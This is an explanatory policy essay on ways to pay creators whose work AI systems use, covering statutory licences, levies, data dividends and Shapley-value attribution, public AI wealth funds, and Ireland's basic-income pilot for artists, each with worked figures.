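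1. AI is worth more to users when it can learn from a broad range of works, including recent ones.
2. The stock of works loses about 1.5% of its value each month, so creators have to keep adding to it.
3. Creators who get no payment add about 21% less, an estimate from the Unsplash study.
4. A royalty on AI companies' sales pays for the missing works, after a collecting society keeps 10% for administration.
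5. Once the flow of new works has recovered, a higher royalty adds nothing to AI's value and only raises prices and administrative costs. The best rate is the smallest one that keeps the flow up.

In symbols, the value that users put on AI is

A = σ^γ × D × μ^m

where D is the stock of works, σ is the share of it that AI companies can use, and μ is the number of new works divided by the number needed to keep the stock fresh, with a maximum of 1. Peukert sets γ at 2.88 and m at 0.5. Without payment, μ is 0.79. The square root of that is 0.89, so AI is worth 11% less to users. The total benefit to society depends on the square of A, so it falls by about 21%, from roughly $101 billion a year to about $80 billion.

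Peukert compares the licence with a licensing market, in which companies need permission, and with an exception, which lets them train without permission or payment. The figures are based on American data.

| Arrangement | Total benefit, $ billion a year | Creators' gain after the cost of new work, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory licence | 98.8 | Almost 0 |
| Licensing market | 84.6 | 32.2 |
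| Exception, no payment | 79.8 | 0 |
| Exception with opt-out | 73.9 | 0 |

The opt-out ranks last because it shrinks the stock of works without paying for new ones. With γ at 2.88, losing 1% of the works reduces the value of AI by almost 3%.

In the simulation, the licensing market does worse than the statutory licence because royalties take about 96% of AI companies' sales, leaving them only $1.3 billion. This makes AI so expensive that users gain $54.9 billion, compared with $96.7 billion under the statutory licence. Real creators have far less bargaining power, so the $14.2 billion gap between the two systems is better read as the harm that extremely powerful rightsholders could do than as a forecast of what ordinary licensing would cost.

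The statutory royalty is also large, at about half of sales, although Peukert calls it modest. Creators receive $2.2 billion and AI companies keep $2.3 billion. The price of AI nearly doubles, but hardly any users leave because the model assumes that most of them value AI at many times what they pay. AI companies now earn far more than the $2.25 billion a year that Peukert assumed, so a much lower rate could raise the same amount.

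Whether paying creators beats paying nothing depends mostly on m, the importance of fresh work. If m were zero, old works would be as useful as new ones, and the exception without payment would do better by nearly $3 billion. But with the other figures unchanged, the statutory licence does better as long as m is above roughly 0.06. The value of m probably varies a lot by field. In mathematics, AI can train on problems whose answers a computer can check, so it may need few new human proofs. In news, Peukert cites an estimate that an article loses half its value for recommendations within 17 hours.

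Peukert also assumes the money goes only to works that would otherwise be missing, whereas a real licence pays for all the works AI uses. Suppose the average work now earns about what it costs, and creators respond to pay as weakly as Indian film producers did. Raising everyone's pay enough to bring back the missing fifth of works would then cost 2 to 11 times as much as the missing works themselves. In the model, money that moves from users to creators is neither a gain nor a loss, so the extra cost barely changes the ranking, but users would pay much more.

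Because a regulator won't find the exact best rate, Peukert advises setting the royalty slightly high. By the model's formulas, a royalty ten percentage points above the best rate would cost society roughly $0.1 billion a year, while one ten points below would cost roughly $7 billion because too few new works would appear. This advice depends on strong competition among AI companies, since a royalty raises prices more when a few companies dominate the market.

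### Paying only for proven losses

In 2024 the economist Joshua Gans found that copyright does better than no copyright for small AI models, whose developers can negotiate with creators. For large models, which are trained on too many works to negotiate over, either could be better. He proposed a narrower remedy that resembles fair use. A company could train without asking, and creators who can show that the AI cost them income could claim the loss afterwards. Creators who expect to recover their losses would have as much reason to work as before, and the company would pay only those who lost income.

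This could be much cheaper than a royalty on every sale, depending on what counts as the loss. In the book example from the first section, AI substitutes cut the author's income from $100,000 to $36,000. If the company had left only her book out of its training data, its AI would have been almost as good, and she might have earned $37,000. The loss from training on her book is then $1,000, while the loss from AI as a whole is $64,000.

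She needs an extra $4,000 to cover the $40,000 cost of writing. An extra $1,000 is too little, so she doesn't write, and $64,000 is sixteen times what she needs.

Claims are also hard to prove, since a single author rarely knows why her sales fell. A collecting society could bring a claim for a whole occupation, using a comparison group as the studies of illustrators did, and share out the award. This seems the most workable version of Gans's idea, though creators would wait years for the money and need other income in the meantime.

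### A levy on AI sales

Mistral, a French AI company, called earlier in 2026 for a European content levy, the most direct form of compulsion. A levy would probably suit Mistral, because its American competitors would also have to pay and companies would no longer have to worry about which works they could legally train on.

Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), published in November after consultations that included Mistral, sets out a more detailed mechanism:

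- **Who pays:** any company that sells access in the EU to a model trained on publicly available content, wherever it is based and wherever it trained the model.
- **How much:** a percentage, still to be decided, of its EU revenue from model access. The money goes into a single EU fund.
- **What it gets:** rightsholders can no longer opt publicly available works out of training.
- **What stays outside:** research, open-source models until someone sells access to them, and content behind a paywall, which owners can still license or withhold.
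- **Who receives the money:** the larger part goes to creators and rightsholders through collecting societies, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. A fixed share goes to libraries, archives, museums, open knowledge projects and public broadcasters.

This keeps exclusive licensing for anyone willing to put work behind a paywall. But it gives creators a new reason to paywall work that people can now read for free, and it doesn't help illustrators who need a public portfolio. The revenue base also needs careful definition, because a search company that uses its own model in its search results may sell no model access. The levy therefore has to assign a value to that use, and Open Future has not settled how to measure it.

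Other proposals differ on whether creators should have a legal claim to the money. *Key Issues* (2026) by Creative Commons, which writes free licences for sharing work, supports a levy to fund the open information ecosystem but not a right for creators to be paid. Such a levy could support a volunteer encyclopedia as well as a novelist. A narrower levy could apply only to AI products that compete with journalism, with the proceeds going to journalists.

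### Two older levies

Germany introduced a levy on tape recorders in 1965 because nobody could police what people copied at home. Many European countries now charge a levy on phones, drives or blank discs and pass the money to collecting societies. France reserves a quarter of its levy revenue for cultural activities such as festivals and training.

These levies also charge people who copy nothing. In 2010 the EU's highest court ruled that countries can't apply them indiscriminately to equipment that businesses clearly buy for other purposes. An AI levy would have the same problem if it charged a factory for using a model to inspect welds. Exempting such uses would be fairer, but it would give sellers a reason to claim the exemption for as many customers as possible.

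American musicians in the 1940s were in a position more like creators' today. Jukeboxes and radio stations were replacing live bands with records that musicians had made. James Petrillo, president of the American Federation of Musicians, stopped members from recording in August 1942. Decca settled in 1943, and Columbia and RCA Victor in November 1944. The companies agreed to pay the union a small royalty on each record they sold, and the union used the money to hire musicians for free public concerts. Congress banned payments to union-run funds in 1947, and after another recording strike in 1948 the companies paid an independent trustee instead.

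The fund paid for new performances that anyone could attend, instead of sending more money to the stars of existing records. A levy on AI could pay for new reporting or illustration in the same way. But Petrillo could stop the supply of new records, whereas AI companies already hold most of the works they need. The fund also depended on record sales, so its income fell when listeners stopped buying records. A levy on chatbot subscriptions could lose income in the same way if AI companies move to advertising.

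### The law in late 2026

**European Union.** Companies can train on works they have lawfully accessed unless the owner has opted out. The Hungarian publisher Like Company claims that Google's Gemini chatbot copied its articles. This is the first case about generative AI to reach the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union. On November 3, 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges, recommended a split answer, summarised in the court's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026).

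Szpunar thinks the rules generally allow training. A chatbot that fetches an article to answer a question is free to report the facts, but it can infringe the publisher's rights if it gets around a paywall or reuses the article's wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, the publisher's only example was a summary of an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Gemini had made up several details, and Szpunar thought the summary probably didn't infringe.

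The judges can reject this advice, but if they follow it, most publishers who lose visits to AI summaries will still have no claim. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, objects that the opinion relies on publishers being able to bargain, though no competition authority has found that they can. The Commission, which proposes EU laws, ran a consultation on copyright and AI from September 29 to November 3.

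**United Kingdom.** In March 2026 the government abandoned its plan to let companies train on any work whose owner hadn't opted out. Most of the 11,520 responses to its consultation had opposed the idea. The government decided not to intervene in licensing for now, and called the evidence on reform limited and uncertain. According to the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), by October a parliamentary committee was asking which minister was responsible for the subject.

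**United States.** Courts decide case by case whether AI training is fair use, and no statute sets a price for training. In 2025 the US Copyright Office recommended letting the licensing market develop and considering extended collective licences where that market fails.

Settlements have produced more money than statutes. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case over books from pirate websites, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. The payment covered only the pirated copies and included no licence for future works, so it gives authors little reason to expect payment for their next book. Universal and Warner, two of the largest record companies, settled with the AI music company Udio in late 2025 and agreed to license music to it, without disclosing the full terms. Deals like these pay for future use, but only when the seller is large enough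 to sue.

In October 2025 the Australian government ruled out a copyright exception for AI training and asked an expert group to consider a paid collective licence, either voluntary or compulsory.

In December 2025, a government working paper in **India** proposed the most compulsory scheme of any of these countries. Developers could train on any work they had lawfully accessed, creators couldn't refuse, and developers would owe royalties once they sold the resulting system. Bot Populi's *who pays for the commons* criticises the plan for paying royalties only to registered rightsholders, through collecting societies, and nothing to open projects such as Wikipedia.

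### Sharing out the money

Whether a licence or levy leads to new work depends on how the collecting society divides the money. Suppose a levy raises $100 million a year for books. The shares below are invented, except for the overhead, which is close to the average Peukert found.

| Deduction | Left, $ million |
|---|---|
| The society keeps 10% for administration | 90 |
| Libraries and open projects get a fifth of the rest | 72 |
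| Publishers get half of what remains | 36 |

Dividing $36 million equally among 60,000 authors would give each $600. But creative income is seldom equal. If the top 1% receive half the money, those 600 authors get $30,000 each and the other 59,400 get about $300 each. A writer who is $4,000 short of covering the costs of a good book probably gets $300 and still doesn't write it.

Peukert's average overhead of 10.1% comes from 19 of the EU's 163 collecting societies, mostly large ones in western Europe that handle music or text. A new society would probably cost more to run, because it would have to find its members and build a database before it paid anyone. In Peukert's model, high overhead can make a royalty not worth charging. Lawmakers could require every society to publish its costs and cap the share it keeps.

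**Usage data.** Radio stations can list the songs they play, but an AI model trained on billions of pages keeps no count of how much each one helped. Societies have three main options:

- They can use outside figures, such as sales or library loans. These are cheap and hard to dispute, but they send money to works that still sell, and AI has hurt the others most.
- They can count the pages that chatbots fetch to answer questions. This is good evidence of current use, but it misses everything a model learned in training.
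- They can measure each work's contribution to a model, which is much harder and closer to a data dividend.

Sampling saves money but makes small creators' payments erratic. If a society checks 1% of chatbot logs, there is about a 61% chance that it will miss an article that chatbots fetched 50 times. If the article does appear in the sample, the society pays its author as though chatbots had fetched it at least 100 times. The society could average several years of samples, or pay a flat minimum to everyone whose work appears in a larger and cheaper check.

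**Authors and publishers.** The HarperCollins offer gives the author $2,500 of each $5,000, or $2,125 after an agent's usual 15%. The Anthropic settlement also splits payments for most trade books equally by default. In 2015 the EU's highest court ruled that Belgium couldn't give publishers half of the money owed to authors for copying. The next year a German court applied similar reasoning to VG Wort, the German collecting society for writers, and publishers there had to pay money back. An EU directive in 2019 then let countries give publishers a share, and German law now gives authors at least two-thirds unless the collecting society decides otherwise.

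Open Future wants authors to have a claim to payment that they can't sign away, so that a publisher can't take it in a standard contract. This helps authors less than it seems to, because a publisher that expects the fund to pay an author $2,000 can offer her an advance that is $2,000 smaller. She gains from her guaranteed share only if other publishers compete for her book or she could publish it herself. The publisher's share may also support new work, since publishers pay for editing and take the risk on unknown writers. A collecting society could ask publishers to show that they spent the money on new books.

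The economist Ruth Towse, whom Peukert quotes, concluded from earlier studies that artists other than "the top few stars" get relatively little through copyright. Paying per use will repeat this pattern, because AI probably uses famous works the most. Collecting societies can reduce the imbalance by paying a higher rate for the first uses of each work or by capping what one rightsholder receives. Large rightsholders may then leave a voluntary society, leaving it with much less to offer AI companies. Compulsory schemes avoid that risk but are still subject to lobbying.

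Paying only for recent works would do more to increase the flow of new ones. Peukert notes that a statutory licence could cover future works alone. If books less than three years old account for a tenth of all use, paying only for those raises the rate per use tenfold. An author who would have received $300 for a new book gets $3,000, most of the $4,000 she needs. Authors of older books would lose a payment that many of them would consider overdue.

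## Paying data dividends

AI systems learn from forum posts, product reviews and photo captions as well as from books and songs, and most of the people who write those posts, reviews and captions will never join a collecting society. A data dividend would pay them too. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist, argued in his 2013 book *Who Owns the Future?* that technology companies should pay people for what they contribute online. Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues (2018) put the idea in economic terms in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, arguing that companies treat data as capital they collect for free, when it is at least partly the product of users' labour.

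If data is labour, better pay should bring better data. Lanier and Weyl add in *Should we treat data as labor?* that a few large companies buy most of the data, so they can hold down its price, as the only employer in a town can hold down wages. They suggest that users form data labour unions, which could strike and vouch for the quality of their members' data, and that regulators consider a minimum data wage. Eric Posner, a law professor, and Glen Weyl, an economist, make a similar case in their book *Radical Markets* (2018).

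Many proposals for a data dividend would pay everyone the same amount. This would be much easier to run than a dividend that, like wages, rose when people did more or better work, but it wouldn't reward them for doing so.

### The same payment for everyone

An equal dividend needs only a pool of money and a list of residents. If AI companies had revenue of $100 billion a year and the US government took 5%, the pool would be $5 billion, or about $15 for each of roughly 340 million residents. That revenue is a reasonable assumption for the near future, since Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's annualised revenue at nearly $47 billion in May. Even a pool ten times larger would pay only about $150 a person.

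Alaska has paid its residents equal dividends since 1982 from a fund that invests part of the state's oil income. Fortune (2026) reports that the fund holds $91 billion and that the 2026 payment is $1,200. But Alaska has only about 740,000 people. Paying $1,200 to every American would cost over $400 billion a year, four times the AI revenue in the example.

An equal dividend can't replace copyright as an incentive, because everyone gets the same amount, whatever they make. The author in earlier sections, who is $4,000 short of covering the cost of a good book, gets $15 whether or not she writes it. People may still consider the payment fair, since nearly everyone has supplied some data.

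### Dividing the money by contribution

A dividend scaled to contribution rewards work, but it requires measuring each person's contribution. The usual starting point is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation.

Suppose an AI company learns from three people. Ana and Ben are reporters covering the same trial, and Chloe writes boiler repair guides. The company earns $60 from either reporter's work alone and $70 from both, because their reports overlap. Chloe's guides add $40 whatever else the company has, so all three together are worth $110. Each person's Shapley value is the average amount they add to earnings across every possible order in which the three could be added.

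| Order | Ana adds | Ben adds | Chloe adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Chloe | $60 | $10 | $40 |
| Ana, Chloe, Ben | $60 | $10 | $40 |
| Ben, Ana, Chloe | $10 | $60 | $40 |
| Ben, Chloe, Ana | $10 | $60 | $40 |
| Chloe, Ana, Ben | $60 | $10 | $40 |
| Chloe, Ben, Ana | $10 | $60 | $40 |
| Average | $35 | $35 | $40 |

For n contributors, the value of contributor i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ V(S with i) − V(S) ]

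where V is what a group's work is worth, S is a group without i, |S| is its size, and the sum runs over every such group. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly that group arrives before i. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) lists four properties that make this method attractive. The payments add up to the total value, equal contributors get equal amounts, anyone who adds nothing gets nothing, and values for separate tasks can be added together.

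None of these properties ensures good incentives. Suppose covering the trial costs each reporter $30. The second reporter adds only $10 of value, so one is enough, but both will cover it because each receives $35. The method also rewards copying. If Ana republishes her reports under a second name and nobody notices, her two names together receive about $43, and Ben's share falls to about $27.

### Estimating contributions to a large model

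An exact calculation needs the value of every possible group. Three contributors form 8 groups, counting the empty one, but thirty form more than a billion, and for an AI model each group could mean another training run. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* therefore samples 64 random orders and reuses results where it can. Ana adds $60 in half of the orders and $10 in the other half, so an estimate of her $35 from 64 orders would typically be off by about $3. Halving that error takes four times as many orders. Sampling is less reliable for works that rarely add value, since 64 orders have a 94% chance of missing a work that adds value in only one order in a thousand.

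Retraining the largest models even a few times is too expensive, so researchers use shortcuts. Influence functions estimate how an output would change if the model had given one training example slightly more or less weight. They compare two sets of small adjustments to the model's parameters (its internal numbers), those that training on the example would produce and those that would make the output more likely. TRAK and LoGra compress the adjustments so that the comparison takes less computation. In a 2024 test on a model with 8 billion parameters, LoGra processed data up to 6,500 times as fast as an earlier method. The test covered a billion tokens (word fragments) of text, but the model had learned from about 15 trillion.

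*Fast-DataShapley* (2025) trains a second model to estimate Shapley values almost instantly. It works for tasks with a known right answer, such as labelling images. Extending it to generative AI would require costly retraining and a good way to score the output.

These shortcuts can go wrong even when their arithmetic is accurate. Removing Ana's reports costs the company $10, and so does removing Ben's, but removing both costs $70. A method that estimates the effect of removing one work at a time would pay the two reporters a total of $20 for work worth $70. Training is also partly random, so two runs on the same data can differ by more than the effect of a single article.

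Dividends may be easier to pay in music, because an AI music company can train on work from fewer owners. *What's a Credit Worth?* (2026) scores each creator's whole catalogue instead of each song, because the catalogue determines who gets paid. It tests LoGra and TRAK on a model trained on 100 catalogues of melodies and harmonies, and accounts for error in the scores when it sets the payments. This is sensible, because a very noisy score would make a creator's pay depend mostly on luck.

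*Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026) describes two alternatives. A company can search its training music for tracks that sound like the output, which catches copies well but can't show that a particular track influenced the result. Or it can record which music the system used as a direct input for each output. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) concludes that neither method fully accounts for training influence or what creators are owed. It also notes that only a minority of music systems document the sources and licences of their training data, and without that information nobody outside the company can do any of this.

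### Why one work earns so little

Even if each work's contribution could be measured perfectly, most payments would be small. If 200 million works shared the $5 billion pool, the average work would earn $25. The author who needs $4,000 would have to contribute 160 times as much as the average work.

Similar works also push down each other's price. If Ana and Ben each sell to the AI company separately, it can tell Ana that it already has Ben's reports and offer her no more than $10, then do the same to Ben. Each reporter would gain if the other refused to sell, but neither can make the other refuse. If they sold together, they could ask for up to $70.

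In the model by Dai and colleagues, the AI company's buying power holds down creators' pay, and similarity between works determines who loses the most. Each creator's work is an imperfect answer to a question that users ask. Creators can reduce their own errors by working harder, but they also share errors that come from following the same conventions or prejudices. Original creators are those with little shared error.

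Suppose an original creator's best effort is worth $1,000 to the company and costs her $500. Each step up in effort costs her more than the last, so half the effort costs only $125. To get her best effort, the company would have to pay the full $1,000 and keep nothing. If it pays half that rate, she puts in half the effort and earns $250 for work worth $500. The company keeps the other $250, which is the most it can make, so it chooses the lower rate and she works half as hard as would be best for everyone.

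For creators whose work is very similar, effort falls less, to about 79% of the best level. The company needs little effort from each of them, but additional effort becomes much more valuable as total effort falls. In a large group, its value is inversely proportional to the square of total effort. At 79% of the best level, a little more effort is worth 1.59 times as much as it is at the best level, which is just enough to stop the company cutting further. Dai and colleagues call the gap between 50% and 79% the originality penalty. The term means that original creators' effort falls further below the best level, not that they get a lower price than imitators.

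The problem can get worse over time. Dai and colleagues assume that the company can't tell original work from imitation when it buys, so it pays the same price for both. Once it has plenty of imitative work, it gains almost nothing from buying more. If four imitators sell for every original creator, only a fifth of the money buys anything useful. The price then can't rise above about a fifth of what original work is worth, so original creators with better options leave.

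More imitative work can't make up for them. As AI improves, imitators rely on it more, so their work has more errors in common. Without original creators, the model's accuracy can never exceed

K = (−σ² + √(σ⁴ + 4λ/β²)) / 2λ

where σ² is the size of the shared error without AI, β is how closely imitators follow it, and λ is how much a more accurate AI adds to it. If σ² and β are both 1, the limit is close to 1 when λ is tiny and 0.5 when λ is 2. This depends on the single price. A company that could identify original work would keep paying for it, so a reliable measure of originality would help even if it were no use for dividing up a dividend.

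### An intermediary that bargains for creators

Dai and colleagues propose a data intermediary that negotiates with the AI company for all the creators and divides the money among them. Collecting societies also negotiate for creators as a group, but their main job is to save everyone the cost of separate deals. The data intermediary has to offset the company's buying power and reward originality.

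It would do this by combining a price per unit of effort with a fixed sum. The price is high enough to bring out the best effort, but alone it can leave the company with no profit, or with a loss once the company covers the intermediary's costs. The fixed sum moves some of the gain from one side to the other. Because it doesn't depend on how hard anyone works, it doesn't weaken the incentive. The table shows the original creator from the last example, assuming the intermediary costs nothing to run and the two sides split the gain equally.

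| | Company sets the price | Intermediary |
|---|---|---|
| Value of her work | $500 | $1,000 |
| Price paid for her effort | $250 | $1,000 |
| Fixed sum she gives back | None | $250 |
| Her cost | $125 | $500 |
| Her gain | $125 | $250 |
| Company's gain | $250 | $250 |

Here the intermediary doubles the creator's gain at no cost to the company. With many creators, the intermediary would set each one's share using a relative of the Shapley value. This measure averages how much a creator's extra effort adds as everyone's effort rises together from zero to the best level.

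The design assumes that the intermediary knows how original each creator is, what their work costs and what they could earn elsewhere, and can observe their effort. Dai and colleagues treat it as a benchmark rather than a finished policy. They think a real version would probably need an exemption from competition law, and that prices would be harder to set once people create work mainly to train AI, because there would be no ordinary sales to compare with. An intermediary that had to estimate originality from today's attribution scores would probably get many creators' shares wrong.

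### What people have tried

In February 2019 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, said that Californians should share in the wealth that companies create from their data, and asked his staff to develop a data dividend. California never enacted one.

Some people have tried to organise users without a law. The Datavakbond, a Dutch data union, set out in 2018 to negotiate with Facebook and Google. Andrew Yang, a former American presidential candidate, started the Data Dividend Project in 2020 to bargain for Californians. Neither could organise a strike that a large platform would notice, because a few thousand users are easy to replace with others like them.

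Shutterstock, a stock-image company, pays contributors whose pictures are in the datasets it licenses to AI developers, roughly in proportion to how many of their pictures are included. *AME* (2026) describes payment by volume as easy to run but says it doesn't account for differences in value. Paying by volume also gives contributors a reason to upload many ordinary pictures.

Pay-per-crawl charges don't depend on measuring contributions. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of websites, began testing a system that lets sites set a price for each page an AI crawler fetches. If the crawler's owner agrees to the price, Cloudflare sends the page, bills the owner and pays the site. At half a cent a page, the author who needs $4,000 would need 800,000 fetches.

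The charge is for each fetch, so an AI company could pay once for a page and use it in a million answers. The system also works only if crawlers identify themselves, and a site that charges may lose out to a similar one that doesn't. Each site therefore has good reason to keep its price low, as with Google's AI summaries, which very few sites opted out of when they could.

Parallel, a startup that builds a search engine for AI agents, is trying to pay by value instead. According to *Compensation Design* (2026), its Index programme estimates the Shapley value of each source that an agent uses. This is much easier than doing the same for training data, because an answer based on five pages has only 32 combinations of sources, and Parallel can test them without retraining a model. But Parallel can't use this method to pay for what the model already learned in training, and somebody still has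 to decide how much better one answer is than another.

### Public AI wealth funds

Governments could also own part of the AI companies and pay everyone a dividend from the proceeds. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would take half the stock of the largest American AI companies through a one-time tax. Roll Call (2026) reports that the bill would apply to companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, and that it is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), the companies or their shareholders might challenge the bill as unconstitutional.

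Senator Bernie Sanders' office says in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that paying out 5% of the fund each year would give every American more than $1,000. The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion. The payment is about 70 times the $15 in the earlier example because it is based on the companies' stock-market value, which reflects profits investors expect far into the future. Several of these companies lose money now, so the fund would have to sell shares to pay the dividend. If share prices stayed flat, it would have only about 60% of its stake left after ten years. The office says the companies would bear any losses, but the dividend would halve if the companies' value did.

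Other proposals are smaller or vaguer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly floated the idea of leading AI companies giving 5% of their equity to American public funds (Moon 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, citing the Financial Times). On Sanders's valuations, that would pay about $100 a person each year. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* describes OpenAI's proposal for a Public Wealth Fund, which would invest in a broad range of companies and could pay its returns directly to citizens. Investing broadly would make the dividend steadier. President Trump has discussed voluntary government stakes, but the White House had released no details by July. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* mentions wealth funds and equity sharing only as possible responses to unprecedented unemployment.

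Sanders justifies his bill partly by saying that AI rests on "the creative work of tens of millions of people", but a novelist would receive the same dividend as anyone else. The fund could reserve part of its $350 billion payout for new work. A tenth would be about 17 times what Patreon pays creators each year, and would still leave about $925 for each person.

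## Guaranteeing creators an income

A dividend of $1,000 a year is too small to let anyone give up a day job, whereas an income floor covers at least part of a person's living costs. The best evidence on how artists use an income floor comes from Ireland, which paid 2,000 artists €325 a week from 2022 to 2026.

### What a floor changes

Suppose a novelist can earn $8,000 a year by writing full time or $20,000 by working in a café, and she needs $18,000 to live on. She would gladly give up $12,000 a year to write, but she can't live on $8,000, so she works in the café. If she also received $18,000 a year whatever she did, she would have $26,000 before tax as a writer and $38,000 in the café. She would still give up $12,000 a year by writing, but she could afford to.

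An income floor also makes it easier to take risks. If a book takes a year to write and has a one-in-five chance of earning $100,000, it earns as much on average as the café job. But someone without savings can't accept a four-in-five chance of a year with no income. With the floor, they would still have $18,000 for the year if the book earned nothing. A floor could therefore bring more people into prize contests, which leave even good authors unpaid while they work.

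But the novelist gets the same $18,000 for one book, three books or none, and the same for a good book as for a bad one. Anyone who would write only for the money would still choose the café job. So a guaranteed income mostly helps people who already want to create something, and it can't direct them to work that others need, such as reporting from a local court.

The economist David Throsby built a theory of artists' work on a similar idea. In his model, artists want to make art and take other jobs to pay for it, so extra income lets them spend more time on art. Traditional models assume that people work more when wages rise. *Testing the Empirical Validity of the Work-Preference Labor Supply Model* (2026) examines Throsby's theory with data from New York. In a Dutch experiment called No Strings Attached, seven creative workers received a basic income for six months. They told the interviewers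 for *Basic income, post-precarious outcome?* that they had used the money to buy time, both for better work and for a better life.

### Ireland's lottery

More than 9,000 people applied for Ireland's Basic Income for the Arts in 2022, and officials judged over 8,200 of them eligible. The government chose 2,000 at random and paid them €325 a week, at a cost of about €34 million a year. Recipients could earn as much as they liked on top of this. The government also paid a control group of about 1,000 other applicants €650 a year to answer the same surveys as the recipients.

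*Basic Income for the Arts Impact Assessment (First year)* (Feldkircher and O'Donnell, 2024) compares how the two groups changed after payments began. *Ireland* (Creatives Unite, 2025) summarises the results after two years.

| Recipients compared with the control group | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Hours a week on creative practice | +8 | +11 |
| Hours a week making work (part of the above) | +3.5 | +5.3 |
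| Chance of finishing a new work in the past six months | +7.7 points | +14 points |
| New works finished | +3.6 | +3.9 |
| Monthly spending on their practice | +€550 | +€250 |
| Chance of having felt depressed or downhearted | −6 points | −15 points |
| Chance of having felt anxious | −8 points | −16 points |

Some of the gap opened because the control group did less work in the arts. The share of that group who had done none in the past six months rose from 6% in October 2022 to 13.5% two years later, while among recipients it stayed between 4% and 5.5%. The payment kept some artists working who would otherwise have stopped, which is what a funder would want if AI were driving artists out. Chatbots and good image generators also arrived during those two years, but nobody has shown how much AI contributed to the decline.

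The lottery makes this a strong trial, and few participants dropped out. In *What happens when you give artists free money?*, Sanders and Piggott (2026) attribute the low dropout rate to the survey payments. The main weakness is that artists reported their own hours and output. They knew who had received the money and that the scheme's future might depend on the results. After one year, recipients reported eight more hours of creative practice a week and one more hour of leisure, but only 2.7 fewer hours in jobs outside the arts. They reported no change in sleep, housework, care, volunteering or exercise. That leaves about six hours a week unexplained. Some may have come from activities the survey didn't ask about, but the reported hours probably overstate the change.

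Six months of payments cost €8,450 per artist, so the 3.9 extra works cost about €2,200 each before any of the money came back in tax. The output figures are hard to interpret, though, because a song and a symphony each count as one work, and a few artists who make many small pieces could account for much of the average.

The Department of Culture, Communications and Sport's *Basic Income for the Arts* reports that the payment did not change the price of commissions, the amount of unpaid work, or applications for arts funding. The result on prices is partly reassuring, since buyers could have responded to the guaranteed income by offering artists less. But buyers didn't pay more for each piece either, so there is no sign that they thought the work had improved.

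### Did it pay for itself?

The government hired a consultancy, Alma Economics, to compare the costs and benefits. Its main finding was that society received €1.39 for every euro of public money. The table totals the yearly figures in the Department of Culture, Communications and Sport's *Basic Income for the Arts pilot produced over €100 million*.

| Item | € million, 2021–25 |
|---|---|
| Payments and running costs, less tax and savings on other benefits | 72.0 |
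| Artists' improved wellbeing | 79.9 |
| Value to audiences | 16.9 |
| Extra income from the arts | 21.8 |
| Income lost from other work | −19.2 |
| Tax on the extra income | 0.9 |
| Total benefits | 100.4 |

Four-fifths of the estimated benefit comes from artists feeling better. If that improvement is worth about a third less than the study assumed, the benefits only just cover the cost. Tim Worstall leaves the improvement out altogether in the Adam Smith Institute's *That Irish basic income for artists did not work, no*. He argues that the scheme produced €16.9 million of art for €72 million, and that people enjoying free money is no reason to tax everyone else.

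Worstall's objection goes too far as a verdict on the whole scheme, because the €72 million from taxpayers goes to the artists. The study values their gain at €80 million, only slightly more than they receive. That is plausible, since over half of them couldn't afford two or more basic items, such as a warm coat, when the payments began. But taxes also do some harm beyond the money they raise. If each euro of tax did 30 cents of such harm, the return would fall from €1.39 to about €1.07.

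Worstall has a stronger case if the aim is to replace an incentive to create. Cash would also improve the wellbeing of hard-up cleaners, so the gain in artists' wellbeing is no reason to choose artists. The value to audiences was about 23 cents for each euro of net cost. That is probably too low, because the accounts stop in 2025 and people may go on reading a novel from the trial for decades. Even so, that value would have to be about four times as high for the art alone to justify the cost.

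The effect on earnings was also small. The department reports that artists earned over €500 a month more from the arts and about €280 a month less from other work. In the yearly accounts, which may count income after tax, the net gain was only about €36 a month per artist. The trial therefore gives little reason to hope that artists will soon earn enough to do without the guaranteed income.

Michael Rushton (2024), in *How should we evaluate guaranteed income for artists?*, recalls a government boss who first asked of every proposal what problem it was meant to solve. Ireland's scheme did well at relieving poverty among artists, but it is much less clear whether it is a good way to get more art.

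### What people in ordinary jobs did with the money

Artists may be unusual in wanting to spend extra time on work. In a trial that began in late 2020, Eva Vivalt and colleagues gave 1,000 low-income adults in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, and gave a control group of 2,000 people $50 a month. They collected data from surveys, official records and a phone app that asked participants how they spent their time.

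Recipients worked one to two hours a week less than the control group, and their partners cut back by a similar amount. Excluding the payment, their income fell by roughly $1,500 to $2,000 a year. They spent most of the extra time on leisure. They didn't move into better jobs, and although they became more interested in starting a business, there was no clear rise in the number who did.

In both trials, people did a little less of their previous paid work. The Irish artists spent the time on art, while most of the Americans rested. A guaranteed income therefore seems to increase output mainly among people who already have something they want to make. It probably wouldn't turn many others into creators, although three years may be too short to learn a new craft and earn from it.

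### When the floor buys the work

A government could ask creators for works in return for a guaranteed income. The Netherlands did this for visual artists from 1949 to 1987 under the Beeldende Kunstenaars Regeling. An artist with too little income offered works to the local authority. A committee judged and priced them, and the price determined how many weeks of income the artist received.

The number of works the authorities bought therefore depended on how much support artists needed, and hardly at all on demand for art. Suppose a painter receives one week's support for each painting and needs help for 20 weeks. He delivers 20 paintings, even if local offices and schools have room for only two. If a week's support is $500, the authority spends $10,000, or $5,000 for each painting it can use, and has to store the other 18.

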